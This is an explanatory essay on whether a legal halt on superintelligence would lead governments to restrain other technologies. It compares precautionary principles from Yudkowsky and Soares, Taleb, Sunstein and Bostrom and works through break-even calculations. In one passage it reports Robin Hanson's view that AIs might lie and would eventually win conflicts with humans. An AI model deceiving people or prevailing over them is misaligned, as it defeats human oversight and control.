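Many people who campaign specifically about the danger of superintelligence want faster progress in other fields. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, says on its website that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite moratorium on AI, has criticised the FDA for years for keeping useful treatments from patients. The businessman Richard Branson, who signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, had earlier invested in lab-grown meat, and his company took options on ten supersonic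 airliners from Boom.

One exception is *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, addressed partly to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. It asks why they haven't made a priority of pausing "other dangerous and disruptive technologies" as well as superintelligence. Opponents of a halt predict exactly this extension to other technologies. But this is only one letter, and it was written to complain that those communities had shown little interest in pausing even AI.

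The movements for faster building are divided over AI. The "abundance" movement, named after a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, wants governments to make it easier to build homes and clean energy and to develop medicines. Klein wrote in 2023 that societies must either adapt to AI more quickly or agree to slow its development. The investor Marc Andreessen lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and blames it for stopping nuclear power. Sam Altman of OpenAI has supported a slower pace for AI while investing heavily in nuclear fusion, though OpenAI would also benefit from cheap electricity.

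These examples show that a person can consistently want to restrain AI and speed up all other technology. They are less reassuring about what would happen after a halt became law. A majority in Congress would depend far more on people who worry about jobs, electricity bills or the power of large companies than on techno-optimists afraid of extinction. Campaigners already seek such allies, and a march on AI companies planned for July 2026 included a healthcare workers' union. If these allies chose the next technology to restrict, they might pick self-driving lorries. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, about as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

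### Would one pause make another easier?

Some advocates of an immediate AI pause argue that it would make a later one more likely. Governments would have to build systems for it, such as ways to track chips and inspect data centres, and could use them again. Officials would also learn from the first attempt, which matters if the second has to happen in an emergency. Finally, these advocates think many people dislike AI but believe technological progress is unstoppable, and would oppose AI more actively if they saw institutions change the course of that progress.

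Opponents of a halt, like its advocates, believe that one act of restraint makes the next easier, and they fear a halt for that reason. The two sides disagree about how far the effect would reach. The tools for enforcing a halt are fairly specific to AI, since a register of chips wouldn't help somebody ban a pesticide. The lesson that governments can stop a technology is more general, and a person who learned it from AI could apply it to gene editing. But people who think governments can steer technology may also ask for more of a technology, as Americans now do with nuclear power.

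An unpopular restriction can make the next one harder to impose. Public health officials closed schools and businesses in 2020, and by September 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting those officials' power. A halt on AI would interfere much less with daily life than a lockdown, especially if people could keep using existing models, so it might not provoke the same backlash unless it caused a recession.

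*How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics*, by Jan Goebel, Christian Krekel and colleagues (2015), is the closest thing to a study of how a halt affects the public. It uses surveys of Germans from before and after the Fukushima accident. After the accident, Germans became more worried about the environment, and more of them described themselves as very averse to risk. Environmental worry declined again after the government shut the oldest reactors and announced that it would phase out nuclear power.

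Worry often fades on its own, so the closures may not explain all of the decline. But worry fell especially among Green voters and people who lived near the oldest reactors, who had the most reason to feel relieved. This suggests that the closures calmed people after the accident had alarmed them. If a halt on AI had the same effect, the public would be less inclined to restrict other technologies, and also less likely to become the active opponents of AI that advocates hope for.

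## Is there a principle that would stop restraint at AI, and how much would spread have to cost to matter?

Many of the best-known advocates of a halt on AI want other technologies to advance faster. But a halt lasting decades would outlive some of them, and later officials would need a reason to treat AI differently from the next frightening invention, such as a principle that applied to AI and little else.

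### AI as the exception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, in *Are you anti-technology?*, they answer no. They publicly support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), making people more intelligent, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They think customers who understand a dangerous invention should be free to risk their own lives on it. They also approve of London's coal burning during industrialisation, which gave many bystanders lung cancer, because it helped raise living standards for everyone.

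They object to superintelligence because it gambles with the whole human species, which they consider different from risking your own life, your customers' lives or even the lives of bystanders. They add that the field is immature and the odds are awful. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 described a global pause, likewise treats AI as a big exception to his general support for innovation.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the exception in more detail in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He works at Anthropic but isn't writing on its behalf. He accepts that governments may regulate flight, medicines, banking and nuclear power too zealously. But he thinks a risk of human extinction makes AI an unusual case, which people should judge separately from regulation in general. In his view, a company that might kill everyone should have to produce a safety case, a documented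 argument that its system is safe, at least as detailed as those for reactors and airliners. The company could not legally go ahead until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards.

This is the strong precautionary principle, and Carlsmith takes the model from the same industries that opponents of a halt use as warnings. But he criticises advocates who would demand a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, because delay has downsides too, and the benefits of each further year must outweigh them. He wants any system of restraint to include a way to approve the next step, and he thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

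Scope, meaning whether a technology could kill everyone, is a much clearer boundary than "dangerous technology", and it protects most of the technologies that opponents of a halt worry about. No reactor, gene therapy or supersonic airliner could plausibly do that. But anyone who accepts the scope test should also want restraint on mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating them, because immune systems might not recognise them and they could then spread through people, animals and plants all over the world. Restraint on mirror bacteria would not be a case of precaution spreading from AI, because the scientists reached their conclusion on biological grounds and would have done so without any fear of AI.

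Human intelligence enhancement is a more awkward case. Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the halt's leading advocates, want to speed it up because they hope that enhanced people could work out how to control AI. Carlsmith points out that enhanced humans might also seek power, and that their values would differ from other people's. If he is right, somebody could use the reasoning behind the halt to forbid enhancement too.

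### Precaution against ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and four colleagues tried to define a boundary more exactly in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They would reserve precaution for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system, such as the world's food supply. Anyone who wanted to take such a risk would have to show that it was almost certainly safe. For all other risks, they recommend weighing costs and benefits as usual.

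They single out ruin because small chances of it add up. If somebody takes n gambles, each with probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − p)^n. A 1 in 1,000 chance may look acceptable once, but someone who takes it 1,000 times has only a 37% chance of survival (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). Ruin is permanent, so past winnings can't make up for it. An industrial accident that kills ten people is terrible, but the rest of society survives it and can learn from it.

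Taleb's group says the precautionary principle does not apply to nuclear power. A reactor accident can do great harm, but the harm is local, and scientists understand it well enough to weigh it against the benefits. This supports the view that AI is an exception, since a government could forbid AI under the principle and still build reactors.

But Taleb's group includes genetically modified crops among the technologies to restrict. They argue that modified plants can spread beyond control, and that an unforeseen flaw in a crop grown everywhere could threaten the world's food supply. Most plant scientists find this far-fetched. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no good reason to think the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb's group would answer that twenty years without a disaster is weak evidence against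 a rare one.

Both sides in that dispute could accept the principle as written. They disagree about whether modified maize could ruin the world's food supply, which is a question about biology that the principle cannot settle. Taleb's principle, as his group applies it, would also support Europe's rules on modified crops, which are the clearest case of restraint spreading from one technology to another. The argument about accumulation makes the boundary even harder to maintain. If society must refuse small risks of ruin because they add up, officials have a reason to keep restricting more technologies, and nobody can prove that a new technology's risk is exactly zero.

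### Sunstein's narrower version

Cass Sunstein, who thinks nobody can be precautionary about everything, proposed a narrower rule in *Laws of Fear* (2005) for possible catastrophes of unknown probability. Regulators would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call maximin. They would also have to consider how much the precaution costs and whether it could itself cause a catastrophe.

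These conditions make a decision about AI a poor precedent for other technologies, because each one needs its own comparison. They also make the decision about AI harder. Building superintelligence could at worst cause extinction, but a halt might lead to global tyranny or leave people without defences against a pandemic that better AI could have stopped. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only if people care fairly little about what they could gain above the safe minimum. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases doesn't meet that condition.

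### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed another approach in 2002, differential technological development. Governments would slow dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster), and speed up those that reduce it. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022, describing three kinds of technology worth speeding up: safety measures that make a dangerous technology less harmful, defences such as vaccines, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk.

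This approach has an advantage over the others in limiting spread, because it requires officials to promote technology as well as restrain it. A government that halted AI on these grounds should also pay for vaccines and better detection of new diseases. But officials would have to decide which technologies were dangerous, and many are both dangerous and protective. A reactor can replace a coal plant, but the facilities that enrich its fuel could also make material for bombs. Some virologists defend experiments that make viruses more dangerous, arguing that the work helps prepare for pandemics.

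The table shows roughly how each principle would treat four technologies. "Probably" marks an inference where those who proposed the principle haven't given a clear verdict.

| Principle | Nuclear power | Modified crops | Making pathogens more dangerous | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Allow | Probably allow | Probably restrain | Restrain |
| Ruin (Taleb's group) | Weigh costs and benefits | Restrain | Probably restrain | Probably restrain |
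| Catastrophes of unknown probability (Sunstein) | Probably weigh costs and benefits | Probably weigh costs and benefits | Probably restrain | Depends on the cost and dangers of a halt |
| Differential development | Depends on the risk of weapons | Probably allow | Slow | Slow, but speed up safety research |

All four principles would probably restrain some work on pathogens, so none would limit restraint to AI. But three would leave most modern technology alone, and Taleb's would too if his group is wrong about crops.

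A principle constrains courts and agencies only if legislators put it in the law. When EU judges ruled on gene editing in 2018, for example, they relied partly on the preamble to the law on genetically modified crops. If legislators wrote in the preamble to an AI halt that it rested only on the risk of extinction, an agency would find it harder to cite the halt as a reason to restrict warehouse robots. A later legislature could still ignore that limit.

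### Everyone has an exception

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who call AI an exception are making an old mistake. In *This time is always different* (2026), he argues that most of the big changes of the past few centuries were unprecedented in some way. In each case, the people who feared the change had welcomed others, and could describe how this one might cause huge losses. They often blocked a change in some region for a time, and he says that on average this went quite badly for the region.

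Hanson would therefore need concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad. He considers several, including that AIs will be more intelligent than people, might lie, and will change more of society at once, but he doesn't think these reasons set AI apart from earlier changes. He sees AIs as humanity's descendants, which learn its values from its writing, and he thinks people should accept that descendants will differ from their ancestors and eventually win conflicts with them.

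Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a risk to the whole species is the concrete reason Hanson asks for. But his argument points to a problem that remains even if every advocate of a halt is sincere. Suppose there are five groups, and each wants to stop a different technology (AI, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, gene editing or geoengineering) and speed up the others. If they vote for each other's bills, all five technologies stop, although every group wanted progress in four of them.

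A commenter replied that Hanson's evidence comes from regional bans, while the proposal is for a global halt. A region that bans a technology can lose business and influence to places that allow it, which would not happen under a global halt. But the region can also adopt the technology later, after others have made the mistakes, which would be impossible if everyone had stopped. Evidence from regional bans could therefore overstate or understate the harm of a global halt.

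The track record Hanson cites also has two gaps. People can look back only on changes that humanity survived, so the record would contain no extinctions even if some past gambles had been reckless. Another commenter suggested that opponents of a change usually stop it when they are right. The changes that went ahead would then look safer than a typical change that people feared.

Hanson adds that the world has not seen a committee with the power to wait until a change seems good and only then allow it, and that committees have typically blocked change indefinitely. This is too strong, because the FDA has this power over individual medicines and approves dozens of new ones every year. The National Institutes of Health also began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years. Hanson's claim is more defensible for a committee with authority over a whole technology in every country,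 because no such committee has existed.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues against long delays from the interests of people who are already alive. He leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that people today have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it immediately would kill everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life than never launching when:

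(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33% (1 − 40 ÷ 60).

Few people want to wait forever, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the simplest version, the best delay is:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

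Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, because people with a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year live another 40 years on average. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth every year, the best delay is about eight months.

Carlsmith thinks the 2.5% is too high by enough to matter. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Using 0.75% in the same formula raises the best delay in this example from eight months to more than 11 years. Carlsmith's figure is better for short delays, since most people alive today are young and will not die soon. It becomes too low over several decades, as they age. A delay of several years is therefore much easier to defend than Bostrom's simplest model implies, even if only people alive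 today count.

Carlsmith also thinks ignoring future people is a glaring moral omission. For them, the main risk of delay is that something else destroys civilisation first, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. He puts that risk at about 0.1% a year. On his figures, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects research to keep achieving this for years, though maybe not for decades.

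In more detailed models, Bostrom finds that it is best to pause after somebody has built a roughly human-level system but before its wide release, because researchers could then test the real system. The best pause often lasts months or a few years, which would give voters and regulators little time to get into the habit of prohibiting technologies.

### What could go wrong with a pause

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Governments might exempt their armed forces, and AI development might move into secret military programmes. A pause might come too early, seem pointless, and make people less willing to support a later one. It might cause a recession and general pessimism, with people fighting over a fixed stock of resources. Or a short moratorium might become a permanent ban. He thinks this is a particular danger under a tightly enforced international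 agreement, because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

He also explains how a ban could become permanent without anybody intending it. If the people in charge are neither very old nor very ill, they personally gain by waiting a few decades for a safer launch. When those decades have passed, a new group of the same age will be in charge, with the same reason to wait.

Bostrom lists fourteen dangers of a pause, including some fairly remote ones. None is that precaution would spread to unrelated technologies, though a lasting pessimism could have a similar effect. Since he was looking for ways a pause could do harm, the omission is some evidence against the argument about spread, but it doesn't refute it.

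Grace thinks worries about excessive regulation are badly out of proportion, because the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She expects badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down unintentionally, which she considers the same small harm as regulating too much.

Grace claims that overregulation would do little harm. If the danger from AI is as great as she believes, that is true of ordinary excess, such as pointless paperwork. But rules that drove research into secret military programmes would make AI more dangerous. Never building superintelligence would also be a significant loss, so her claim depends on another she makes, that people would eventually restart AI development.

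### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much harm the spread of precautionary regulation would have to do to outweigh a halt's safety benefit. Its inputs are illustrative, and it leaves out whatever people would lose by not having better AI.

Suppose the chance that a halt on AI causes restraint to spread is q, and that this spread would destroy a share c of future welfare. Suppose the halt also reduces the chance of extinction by d. Extinction would destroy all future welfare, so the expected gain in safety is about d and the expected loss from spread is q × c. Spread outweighs the gain only if:

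q × c > d

If q is 20% and c is 5%, for example, the expected loss is 1%. A halt that reduced the risk of extinction by two percentage points would still be worthwhile, and one that reduced it by half a point would not. (The exact threshold is slightly higher than d, because spread does no harm if everyone dies anyway.)

To estimate c, suppose that spread reduces economic growth by 0.5 percentage points a year for 50 years. Income after 50 years would be about 22% lower than it would have been without spread (e^(−0.005 × 50) ≈ 0.78). This is a severe assumption, since half a point is at the top of the plausible range for how much all American regulation reduces annual growth.

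A 22% loss of income reduces welfare by a much smaller percentage, because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling adds the same amount. Suppose life is barely worth living on $1,000 a year, and that without spread the average income would grow by 2% a year from $50,000 to about $136,000. Welfare after 50 years would then be ln(136), or about 4.9, and spread would reduce it by about 0.25, or 5%.

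The loss also depends on whether growth recovers. The table continues the example and shows how much lower welfare would be than without spread.

| Years after the slowdown begins | Growth recovers after 50 years | Growth never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 4% | 8% |
| 200 | 3% | 13% |

If growth recovers, society stays 22% poorer than it would have been, but this matters less as everyone gets richer. If growth never recovers, the loss keeps increasing and approaches 25%. The next table shows how many percentage points the risk of extinction would have to fall to make up for the spread.

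| Share of future welfare lost | 5% chance of spread | 20% chance of spread | 50% chance of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 5 | 12.5 |

The argument about spread matters most to people who expect a halt to reduce the risk of extinction by about one or two percentage points. Someone who expects a reduction of ten points should worry about spread only in the most extreme case, where it is as likely as not and the slowdown is permanent. Someone who expects a reduction of 0.1 points should worry in every case but one, but has little reason to want a halt anyway, so the argument would rarely change their mind.

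### Medicine, future people and other disasters

Diminishing returns to income are less reassuring if restraint spreads to medicine. Robert Hall and Charles Jones, whom Bostrom cites, argued in 2007 that extra spending matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life keep their value. Suppose medicine could eventually cure ageing without superintelligence, and spread delayed the cure by 12.5 years. At today's death rate, about 9% of the people now alive would die during the delay and lose nearly all the extra centuries they might have had. For people alive today, c would then be about 9% instead of 5%, or about 27% at Bostrom's higher death rate.

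Temporary spread looks much less important when future generations count. In the example where growth recovers, society ends up 12.5 years behind. If humanity lasts another 10,000 years, that is about 0.1% of its future, whereas extinction would destroy all of it. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, when future people count, even very long delays can in principle be worthwhile if they make survival more likely. A permanent slowdown is different because it would harm every later generation too.

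People who care mainly about the distant future should therefore worry less about lost income than about whether spread would make another disaster more likely. Carlsmith estimates the risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. If restraint spread to vaccines and disease surveillance and raised that risk to 0.12%, the extra risk over 50 years would be about one percentage point. A halt that made AI five points less likely to destroy humanity would reduce the total risk by only about four points. But if restraint spread to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, it could reduce the risk further.
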